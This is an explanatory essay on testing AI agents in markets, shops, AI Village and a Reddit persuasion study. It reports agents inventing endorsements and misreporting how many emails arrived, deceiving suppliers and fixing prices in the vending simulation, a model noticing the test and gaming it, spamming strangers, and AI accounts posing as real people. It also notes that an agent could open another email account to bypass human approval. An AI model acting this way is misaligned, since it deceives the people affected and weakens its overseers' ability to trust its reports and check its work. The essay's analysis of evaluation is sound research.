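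The models kept overtaking each other in profit. In the version with extra tools, the study compared four models, and pairs of them swapped places 21 times during the month, an average of more than three swaps for each of the six pairs. When the same models were ranked by a score for how well they used the tools, no pair swapped places. In the other three versions, the profit rankings had 19 to 29 swaps and the rankings by the corresponding process scores had 2 to 8.

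Agents with similar profits also differed in ways that matter to users. With the trading rules, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.77% and GPT-5.4 gained 5.74%, but DeepSeek passed 88% of the checks on hard rules, such as limits on borrowing, while GPT-5.4 passed only 68%. Failing about a third of these checks is a problem for a client even if the agent makes money that month.

The process scores are steadier partly because they average over many decisions, while a few large price moves can determine an account's profit. The scores could still be consistently wrong, because language models graded several parts of the process and a grader's bias would affect every day's ranking in the same way. The scores also don't predict profit very well. Grok 4.20 earned the most in the version with extra tools, despite scoring lowest for using them.

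### Replaying past prices

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaForgeBench*, object to all live trading tests. A live result depends on the weeks in which the agents traded, so no one else can reproduce it. Even with the same price data and at temperature zero, the same model produced different series of trades when the researchers ran it several times. Models also tended to buy just after selling, or sell just after buying, and instructions to hold for a minimum time did not fully stop this.

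A model that judges each situation from scratch can reverse its decision when an indicator changes slightly. Alpha Arena's prompts reduced this risk by including the model's open positions and its exit plans, which may be why Claude could hold its bitcoin through 443 prompts.

In AlphaForgeBench, a model instead writes a trading strategy as a program, and the testers run the program on past prices. The same program always makes the same trades, so runs differ only in the program the model writes. Six models wrote 35,190 programs for 903 tasks. On the 270 tasks that the researchers designed to vary in difficulty, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the average Sharpe ratios by less than 0.008.

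This gives repeatable results, but it tests whether a model can design a strategy, not manage an account as conditions change. The programs' trades also carry a fixed 0.1% fee and never move the price.

Testing on past prices also brings back the problem of hindsight. A model asked in 2026 to trade as if it were March 2020 may remember that the market crashed that month and then recovered. Hindsight also inflated the forecasting scores in the study of date-filtered searches, but there the later information came from web pages instead of the model's training. AlphaForgeBench is less exposed than a test that asks for a decision on each date, because the model writes general rules. But its assets include Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, and a model that knows these shares did well could write rules that keep it invested.

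Replays avoid this problem if the prices are newer than the model's training data. The six models in Alpha Arena's first season came out before October 2025, so their training data can't include the outcome, and a tester could run each of them hundreds of times on the recorded prices. Accounts of $10,000 would hardly have moved those prices, so paper trades should be a fair approximation once the tester subtracts fees. The tester could then count how often Qwen beats GPT-5 in that market. This would require the original models, which providers eventually withdraw, and the full instructions, part of which Nof1 had not published at the time. Newer models may have been trained on reports of the crash in DeepSeek's account, so testing them would require newer prices.

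## Project Vend: a real shop and its simulated counterpart

All the models in Alpha Arena traded during the same 17 days. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs ran a single AI shopkeeper and compared its results in spring 2025 with its results later that year. The shop lost money at first and then began to make some, but by then they had changed the model, its tools, its instructions and much else, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the new model.

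Andon Labs also has a simulated shop, which it can reset and run as often as it likes. It built the simulation before the real shop opened and later revised it to include problems from real shops.

### The first simulation

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine with 12 slots. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks for suppliers on the web, orders by email and sets prices, while a second agent stands in for the person who fills the machine and collects the cash.

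The simulation uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a usual price, the usual daily sales at that price, and how much sales change with price. If a drink usually sells 10 cans a day at $2, and sales fall by 1.5% for each 1% rise in price, then at $2.20 it sells about 8.5 cans. The program then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and choice of products, and adds random noise. GPT-4o also writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about those companies.

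A run lasts 2,000 messages, or fewer if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907. One person, who played once, finished with $844.

Sonnet increased its starting $500 in only three of the five runs, and in the worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. The average across all five was $2,218, so the three successful runs must have averaged about $3,400.

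Most of the failures began when the agent told its helper to fill the machine on the morning a delivery was expected, before the goods had arrived, and the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in its shortest run Sonnet declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee kept appearing, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Overloaded memory doesn't seem to be the main cause, since the day an agent's memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day its sales stopped.

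### The office shop in spring 2025

The real shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month. According to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's first report on the experiment, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs employees refilled the shelves.

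The stock, the money and the customers were real, but the suppliers were partly staged. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and the email tool could not send messages to the outside world. The first phase therefore tested how the agent dealt with real customers much more than with real suppliers.

Claudius found specialist suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had it for free. For a time it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop's steepest loss came after metal cubes became a craze among the staff and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid.

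Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after writing notes about a meeting that also never happened, in which Anthropic's security team explained everything as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused this, and it happened only once.

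### What changed before the second phase

By December 2025, weeks with a loss had become rare. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, lists the changes that came before or during the improvement:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, later Sonnet 4.5 |
| Tools | Web search, notes, price changes | Also a web browser, customer records, the cost of each item in stock, payment links and reminders |
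| Procedures | Claudius often quoted a price without research | Claudius had to check prices and delivery times first |
| Other agents | None | A supervising "CEO" called Seymour Cash, and Clothius, which made branded goods |
| Locations | One fridge in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London |
| Equipment | No engraving in-house | A laser machine for engraving metal cubes |
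| Customers | New to the shop | Months of practice, but less interest in haggling |

There wasn't even a clean break between the phases, because Anthropic and Andon Labs kept adjusting the set-up throughout.

Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes and doubts that the CEO, Seymour Cash, helped. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. In one message, it set a revenue target of $15,000, noted that the shop had taken in $2,649.20, and miscalculated the difference by about $64.

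These judgements are plausible, but they rest on comparing the shop before and after each change. The fall in discounts may be due as much to Anthropic's stricter prompts, or to the customers, who had begun to tire of asking for deals.

Customers could still lead the agents into mistakes. One asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another customer invented a block of votes to persuade Claudius that an employee called Mihir had won the election for CEO. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

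Anthropic then let new customers, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, try the set-ups from both phases. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the newsroom's agent started with $1,000 and bankrupted itself by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism mentions a second agent acting as CEO, so this was probably the newer set-up. If so, a system much like the one that had begun to make money in Anthropic's offices failed with customers who were trying to break it.

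### Separating the causes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's weekly profit depends on the model and the set-up around it like this:

| | Old tools and procedures | New tools and procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | −$100 | $0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −$20 | $150 |

Changing both the model and the tools raises weekly profit by $250. The new model adds $80 with the old tools but $150 with the new ones, because a better model can use better tools more effectively. Anthropic observed only the old model with the old tools and the new model with the new tools, at different times, and the customers had changed in between.

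To separate the causes, it would have had to run all four combinations over the same weeks. It could have put one combination in each of the four machines it had by the end, and rotated them regularly in case London buys more snacks than New York. Even then, employees of one company tell each other which tricks work, so what they learned from one machine could still affect the others.

Bringing back the unchanged first-phase agent in December would have helped Anthropic check the effect of the change in customers. If that agent had made money, easier customers would have been the likely reason. The *Wall Street Journal* test came closest to comparing the two set-ups with the same customers, but each set-up combined a model with its tools and procedures, so the test could not separate their effects. If the reporters tried one set-up after the other, they also had practice by the time they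 reached the second.

Fully separating the effects of the CEO, the merchandise agent, the tools, the procedures and the model would take 2⁵, or 32, versions of the shop, one for each combination. A smaller test would undo one change at a time from the full second-phase version, which takes six versions including the full one. Even that is slow with real customers. If a machine's weekly profit has a standard deviation of $100 and the tester wants to detect a difference of $50, each version needs 63 weeks of trading, by the formula used earlier for repeated runs.

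### Andon Labs' later shops

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records more than 500 customers, six models and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly helped them.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, and agreed to include a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent eventually asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders. At another machine, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a person had to approve every purchase, so the shop's accounts understate what the agent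 would have lost on its own.

In April 2026, the company opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by a Claude agent called Luna. Luna had $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), and the lease cost $7,500 a month. The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the weekend rush.

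By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If the budget covers rent, five months' rent would explain $37,500 of the drop. A human manager might have lost as much in the same premises, but there is no second shop to compare it with.

It is also hard to say how much of the work Luna does. One clerk said it was almost as though he ran the store while an AI had a checklist, and he sometimes ignores its requests to stay on the shop floor. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself, and needed a reminder.

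Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm. In its first week of buying stock, the café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026). The company later replaced the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.5, and the results seemed to improve. In a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) warned that the two models are hard to compare because Gemini ran the café while newspapers were covering its opening. GPT-5.5 was harder to manipulate than Gemini, which had given a customer a 99% discount on request. But it also turned down an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in exchange for something free, which Petersson thought might have been a good deal.

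### From the shops back to the simulation

Anthropic describes the office shop as the next step after Vending-Bench, the first simulation. The employees who refilled the shop's fridge did the job of the simulation's second agent.

Andon Labs then released Vending-Bench 2, in which the agent again starts with $500 but must run the business for a full simulated year. The score is the money in its account at the end. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, lists the main additions as dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Suppliers can also go out of business. Andon Labs has said its real machines inspired this messiness, but the published accounts don't link each addition to an incident.

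The refund demands have the clearest likely origin, since the August 2025 report describes customers who kept asking for refunds while Andon Labs was slow to respond. The dishonest suppliers can't have come from the first month in Anthropic's office, because Andon Labs was the wholesaler then.

The failures in the two settings overlap only in part:

| Problem | Simulation | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
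| Wrong picture of events | Agents tried to stock goods that had not arrived | Claudius invented a colleague and a payment account |
| Escalating language | Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second to pay a refund | A CEO agent wrote of a "nuclear" payment crisis |
| Giving in to customers | Impossible in the first version, where customers couldn't talk | Discounts, free goods and nearly free credit |
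| Impersonation | No such test documented | A copied Slack profile and an invented vote |
| Deceiving suppliers | Agents lied about rival offers | Andon Labs was the wholesaler in the first phase |
| Fixing prices with rivals | Common when agents compete | No competing AI shops in the office |

The worst losses in the offices came from customers who argued, joked or lied, behavior the original simulation could not produce. The documents do not show that later tests included attempts to haggle over discounts, impersonate staff or propose illegal contracts.

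Agents also misbehaved in the Arena, a version of the simulation where several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. In one contest, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three models did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, kept goods it had not paid for.

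The agents in real shops were usually too generous, while those in the simulation were often ruthless. This difference may come from the models rather than the setting, because most of the reports from the office shops concern models from 2025, and the models that cheated in the simulation were released in 2026.

### Current scores

The table combines the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with the three models that the company added in September 2026.

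| Model | Average final balance | Spread | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 | 5 |

Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times the best score.

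Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, far less than the spread of either. GPT-6 Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is more convincing, though how convincing depends on what the ± figures measure. The lead is about 4 standard errors if they are standard deviations between runs, but only 1.8, just short of the usual threshold for significance, if they are already standard errors of the average.

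Newer models are not always better at running a shop. Petersson reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, and he links this to Anthropic's decision to drop a part of its training that taught business skills. This is another reason not to assume that the new models made Project Vend profitable.

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, points out that a final balance also shows little about why an agent did well or badly. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November, and its reasoning suggests one cause. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the model recognised the test and recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Petersson describes a Fable run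 in which the model considered refusing a refund because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt.

Andon Labs has tried two ways around this. One is to copy a real shop's history into a simulation and continue from there, which Petersson says makes models much less likely to notice they are being tested. The other is to abandon simulation, as in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models invent their own businesses and compete for real profit. Eight of the businesses listed early on had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. They included Santa Picked Up and Same Day Funeral Programs, which would have different customers and busy seasons whichever model ran them.

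## AI Village: agents that write to strangers

The research group AI Digest has run AI Village in public since April 2025. The agents in AI Village have emailed people who had never heard of the project. Unlike the customers of Project Vend, who chose to deal with an AI shopkeeper, these people were not asked beforehand, and their reactions changed the conditions for later trials.

Each agent has its own computer with internet access and a Google account for email, and shares a group chat with the other agents. About every 40 actions, the agent writes notes on what to remember, then continues with only its notes and the latest events in its context. It keeps its notes when the organisers set a new goal.

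The Village began with four agents that ran for two hours each weekday. By the end of December 2025, the organisers had set 16 goals for 19 models (Tekofsky, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*). In 2026, the Village cost about $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents running 20 hours a week, or roughly $8 per agent per hour (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). An outside observer reports a larger Village, with 27 agents running for eight hours a day (Kozobarich, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*).

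| Goal | Start | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | April 2025 | 66 | $1,984 |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people | May | 48 | 23 people came to a park |
| Run the most profitable merchandise shop | June | 31 | About $200 in sales |
| Design and run an experiment on people | September | 36 | 39 participants, no control condition |
| Reduce global poverty | October | 46 | A website for checking benefits |
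| Create a popular daily puzzle game | November | 48 | About 25 visitors |
| Do random acts of kindness | December | 19 | Hundreds of emails, several complaints |

While the agents worked on their first goals, viewers could write in the group chat and often helped agents that were stuck. The organisers closed the chat to the public in summer 2025, so the later results depend less on human help.

### 300 emails with invented endorsements

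For the poverty goal, Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that checks which benefits a person can claim, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. They then promoted their puzzle game to games journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, most of them containing false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

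One charity, Heifer International, replied. Two of its representatives turned the website down, one writing to Opus 4.1 and the other to Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet told the group that Heifer had declined but had "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". In later emails, Sonnet wrote that a senior director had tested the website, Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it, and Opus wrote that Heifer was deploying it around the world. Opus's notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim.

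Most of the agents also started inventing things in their emails about the game after writing five to ten accurate ones. Opus wrote that many teachers used the game as a warm-up, and Sonnet 3.7 added made-up testimonials and user numbers.

The agents' own count of these emails is unreliable too. In AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agents report that all 60 of their emails to healthcare organisations arrived. That is hard to reconcile with a few dozen deliveries out of 300. The agents apparently counted every message that did not bounce as delivered. A tester would need better evidence than the agent's own account to find out how many people a trial affected.

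### The Christmas emails

The organisers did not stop the emails at that point. On 22 December, they asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), another machine-written summary. They carefully checked that each email had been sent, but rarely got the confirmation the goal required. GPT-5.2 even told one educational charity that no reply was needed. The summary mentions one warm response, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

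On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, to thank him. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the public logs. The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It needed several sessions at the computer to fill in the address, subject and text, then recorded a success when the number of emails in its "Sent" folder rose from 58 to 59. The email ended with a notice that the sender was an AI system and that conversations with it are published online by default.

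Pike wrote on social media that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. The programmer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not kindness. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, answered "Stop."

On 26 December, the organisers told the agents to email only people who had contacted them first. They also banned comments and code contributions on GitHub. Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, said they probably should have changed the instructions during the poverty goal. He thought the emails had wasted little time, but recipients had reacted more negatively than the organisers expected.

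Willison objected more to the lack of human review before an email went to a stranger than to the false statements. The organisers have since required agents to submit the recipient and text of such emails to a person, who approves a message only if it should be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents may still reply without approval to people who write first.

This safeguard is weaker than the block in ClawBench because it relies on the agent following instructions. An agent with a browser could sign up for another email account and write from there. But the requests are useful data because they show whom an agent would have contacted and what it would have written, without anyone needing to read the email.

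### Why an email is different from a web page

When an agent reads a web page, the page usually stays the same for the next visitor, and the tester can save a copy. But an email takes up the recipient's time even if they delete it. It may also lead them to filter out similar messages, answer the next one angrily or warn other people, and the tester can't restore their earlier attitude.

People who never received the first email can also react to it. Fast Company reports that the philosopher Henry Shevlin got an email from a Claude agent unconnected to AI Village. He posted about it, and more agents wrote to him after seeing the post. Anyone who later tested an agent by emailing Shevlin would be writing to someone who had already heard from several others.

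Low reply rates make the burden worse. Suppose 2% of people reply to one agent's emails and 4% to another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a tester needs about 1,140 emails from each agent. If each recipient spends one minute on the message, the 2,280 emails take up 38 hours of strangers' time, and almost none of the recipients will have wanted the email.

### When agents share an audience

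Statisticians call it interference when one trial affects the result of another. Interference is common in the Village because the agents read each other's messages and work on the same projects. While they were planning the park event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. The other agents believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours.

Interference can also raise a score. In a contest to complete the most games, agents announced which games they were beating, and other agents switched to those games and did better.

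Agents also join at different dates. A newcomer inherits the documents, accounts and reputation that earlier agents created, and any rules the organisers introduced because of those agents. In 2026, an Opus agent joined ClawPrint, a 37-writer blogging site for AI agents, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. The next agent to join would find that one author had written almost every comment.

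Donations show the effect of a shared audience most clearly. Suppose 100 people follow the Village, and 20 of them are willing to give $10 this month, but only once. Agent A writes to all 100 on Monday and raises $100 by persuading half of the willing donors. Agent B writes to the same people on Tuesday, when only 10 willing donors remain. If B is as persuasive as A, it raises $50.

A better agent can lose for the same reason. If B could persuade 80% of willing donors, it would still raise only $80. In general, if A persuades a share a of the willing donors and B a share b, B's total as a multiple of A's is

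b(1 − a)/a

The tester could instead divide the followers at random and let each agent write to 50 of them. With 10 willing donors in each half, A would raise about $50 and B, the better agent, about $80. This works only if the two halves don't influence each other. If someone in A's half complains publicly about AI fundraising, B may lose donors too.

The Village repeated its charity goal in 2026 with newer models and raised $510, about a quarter of the first total. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks it raised less mainly because fewer people were following along, since viewers had given most of the money the first time. An AI-run fundraiser was also no longer new. But viewers could no longer help in the chat, the agents promoted the campaign mostly to other AI agents, and, according to Kozobarich, the agents had rules against contacting strangers. The two totals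 can't show how much each of these changes mattered, or whether the newer models are better fundraisers.

### Which findings the organisers tested again

Tekofsky describes events in the Village as "existence proofs, not controlled measurements". One false endorsement in a log shows that an agent can write one without being asked to. But the Village has run only one copy of most models, so we can't tell from the log how often the model would do so with different notes or colleagues.

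The organisers have followed up a few observations with comparisons. They repeated the games contest without sharing through the group chat, and each agent kept playing whichever game it had found first. This supports the idea that the chat caused the copying. They also gave some of the Village's goals to single agents, which typically did about as well as the whole group.

To check whether the scaffold made a difference, the AI Village organisers added a second copy of Opus 4.5 with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They noticed no major difference between the two copies over four months. But both copies worked in the same Village, and the organisers judged them by general impression, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

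The organisers also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. They found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did it. This search is more systematic than picking out memorable incidents, but it isn't a controlled test. It would also miss most of the false emails, because the agents rarely mentioned any intention to mislead in their reasoning about those.

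They report no controlled test of the emails. Tekofsky suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro may be the most honest agent because its seven emails were truthful. But most of the Claude agents began making false claims in their game emails only after five to ten messages, so seven may have been too few to show whether Gemini would do the same. GPT-5 also sent only seven, and some contained false endorsements. A fair comparison would require giving each model the same notes about Heifer and having it write dozens of emails that nobody receives. AI Digest has released the Village's data and offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing it, so outsiders could build such a test.

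### The r/changemyview experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a more carefully designed test on strangers. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers replied to 1,061 posts without disclosing that an AI had written the replies.

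*Can AI Change Your View?*, their preliminary write-up, describes how it worked. Software picked posts that a model could answer without recent knowledge and assigned each at random to one of three conditions. Models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and the researchers' accounts posted the winner after a delay of at least 10 minutes. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports these results:

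| Replies | What the model had | Share that won a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the author's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community style | The post, with training on earlier successful replies | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users | – | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI replies earned deltas at three to six times the average human rate, but the size of this effect is uncertain. The results leave out the 55% of posts that were later deleted. If the three groups were equally large and the deleted posts would have yielded no deltas, the overall AI rate would be about 6.6%, still more than double the human rate. Each AI reply was also the best of 16 drafts, which makes the average human reply an easy standard to beat.

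Some of the effect may have come from the accounts' lies about who was writing. They posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). An honest human commenter can't invent a life story to suit the argument. The most intrusive part of the study, inferring personal details from people's old posts, brought no clear benefit. Personalised replies did only 1.2 points better than generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

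The write-up says that forum users never said they suspected an AI had written the replies. But Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers later disclosed, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*.

### The defence and the objections

When they told the moderators about the experiment, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that people on this forum ask for opposing arguments anyway. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. Their plan, which Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed them to check a comment shortly after posting it. The plan also included a prompt that falsely told a model the users had given informed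 consent.

Willison reports that the moderators replied that researchers can study persuasion without experimenting on people without their consent. They pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. A copy avoids the harm, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to give researchers data and help, especially when they ask first, but can't accept a study that manipulates its members. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), argues that study participants provide a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks.

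The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". It gave the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without a new ethics review, Search Engine Journal reports.

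After the disclosure in April 2025, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee plans stricter reviews and wants researchers to coordinate with online communities before running experiments.

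Nobody could now repeat the study on the same forum under the same conditions, because its users know that researchers have posted AI replies there and may suspect that any persuasive stranger is a bot. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum can still serve its purpose if people stop trusting that they are talking to humans.

### Consent, notice and compensation

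One way to treat the people an agent contacts more fairly is to ask for their consent before the trial. The tester doesn't have to tell them everything. For example, volunteers could agree to receive some AI-written messages over the next two months without being told which ones. But volunteers may be more patient than strangers, and people who know a test is under way may read every message more suspiciously.

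Consent also depends on accurate information. When the Village's agents recruited people for their own experiment, the organisers had to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

Notice means telling people that they are dealing with an AI or taking part in a test. The email Pike received included a notice, but he had not agreed to receive the email, and it still took up his time. The Reddit users got notice only after the experiment, when some had already changed their minds in response to invented life stories. Early notice lets people stop reading, but it may also change the result, which is why the Zurich researchers left it out.

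Compensating people for their time or losses works best when the loss is easy to price. In the restaurant example, the tester could get the owner's agreement in advance and pay for every empty table, so the owner would lose no money. The staff would not be told which bookings are tests, so they would treat the agent like any other customer. Diners turned away because of a test booking would still not be compensated.

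## Project Deal: repeating a market with the same people

The people in Anthropic's market experiment had volunteered, unlike the strangers who got emails from AI Village. In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell belongings on their behalf for a week, and each employee got $100 to spend. The agents traded in four copies of the market at the same time, but the employees exchanged goods and money for only one.

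### One interview, four markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. One volunteer asked for an agent that talked like a luckless cowboy.
2. Anthropic turned each interview into written instructions and gave them to four agents, one per market.
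3. Each market ran in its own Slack channel. Software called on the agents in random order, and they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They could not consult their owners, and the owners could not step in.
4. The volunteers saw their results from all four markets and ranked them, without knowing which one counted.
5. Anthropic revealed that Run A was the real one. People met to swap their items, and received the $100 as a gift card, plus or minus what their agents had earned or spent.

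The market can be repeated because the agents exchange only promises while it runs. A snowboard sold in Run B is still in its owner's closet, so the same person's agent can offer it again in Run C. Alpha Arena could not be rerun because outside traders set the price of bitcoin, but in Project Deal the agents were the whole market. An agent that starts each run from saved instructions also doesn't remember what colleagues were willing to pay in earlier runs, as people who haggled four times in a row would.

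In Runs A and D, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In Runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, the people who got Haiku should not have had systematically worse belongings or stranger wishes. Many people had Opus in one of these two runs and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results under both models. Because the real run used only Opus, nobody lost real money by having the weaker agent.

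### What the stronger model gained

The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in Run A, and an average of 199 deals per run in the other three. The table compares Opus with Haiku. Its 95% ranges are approximations calculated from the published p-values.

| Measure | Effect of Opus | 95% range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person in a run | +2.07 | 0.9 to 3.3 | Runs B and C |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | −0.2 to 13.5 | 1,150 listings in Runs B and C |
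| Price of an item that each model sold once | +$3.64 | $0.90 to $6.40 | 44 items |
| Price when the seller has Opus | +$2.68 | $0.30 to $5.10 | 782 deals in all runs |
| Price when the buyer has Opus | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 | 782 deals in all runs |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | −0.3 to 0.7 | Survey |

These price differences are large for a market where the median item cost $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

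The last two price estimates compare deals for the same item. Without that adjustment, Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average and Opus buyers $18.63, a gap of $5.55. When the analysis accounted for the item, having Opus saved a buyer only $2.45. Much of the larger gap may therefore come from which items were sold.

The gains also came mostly at other people's expense. Using Opus instead of Haiku would get a seller an estimated $2.68 more and save a buyer $2.45. If everyone switched, these effects would nearly cancel out, and the estimated price would rise by 23 cents.

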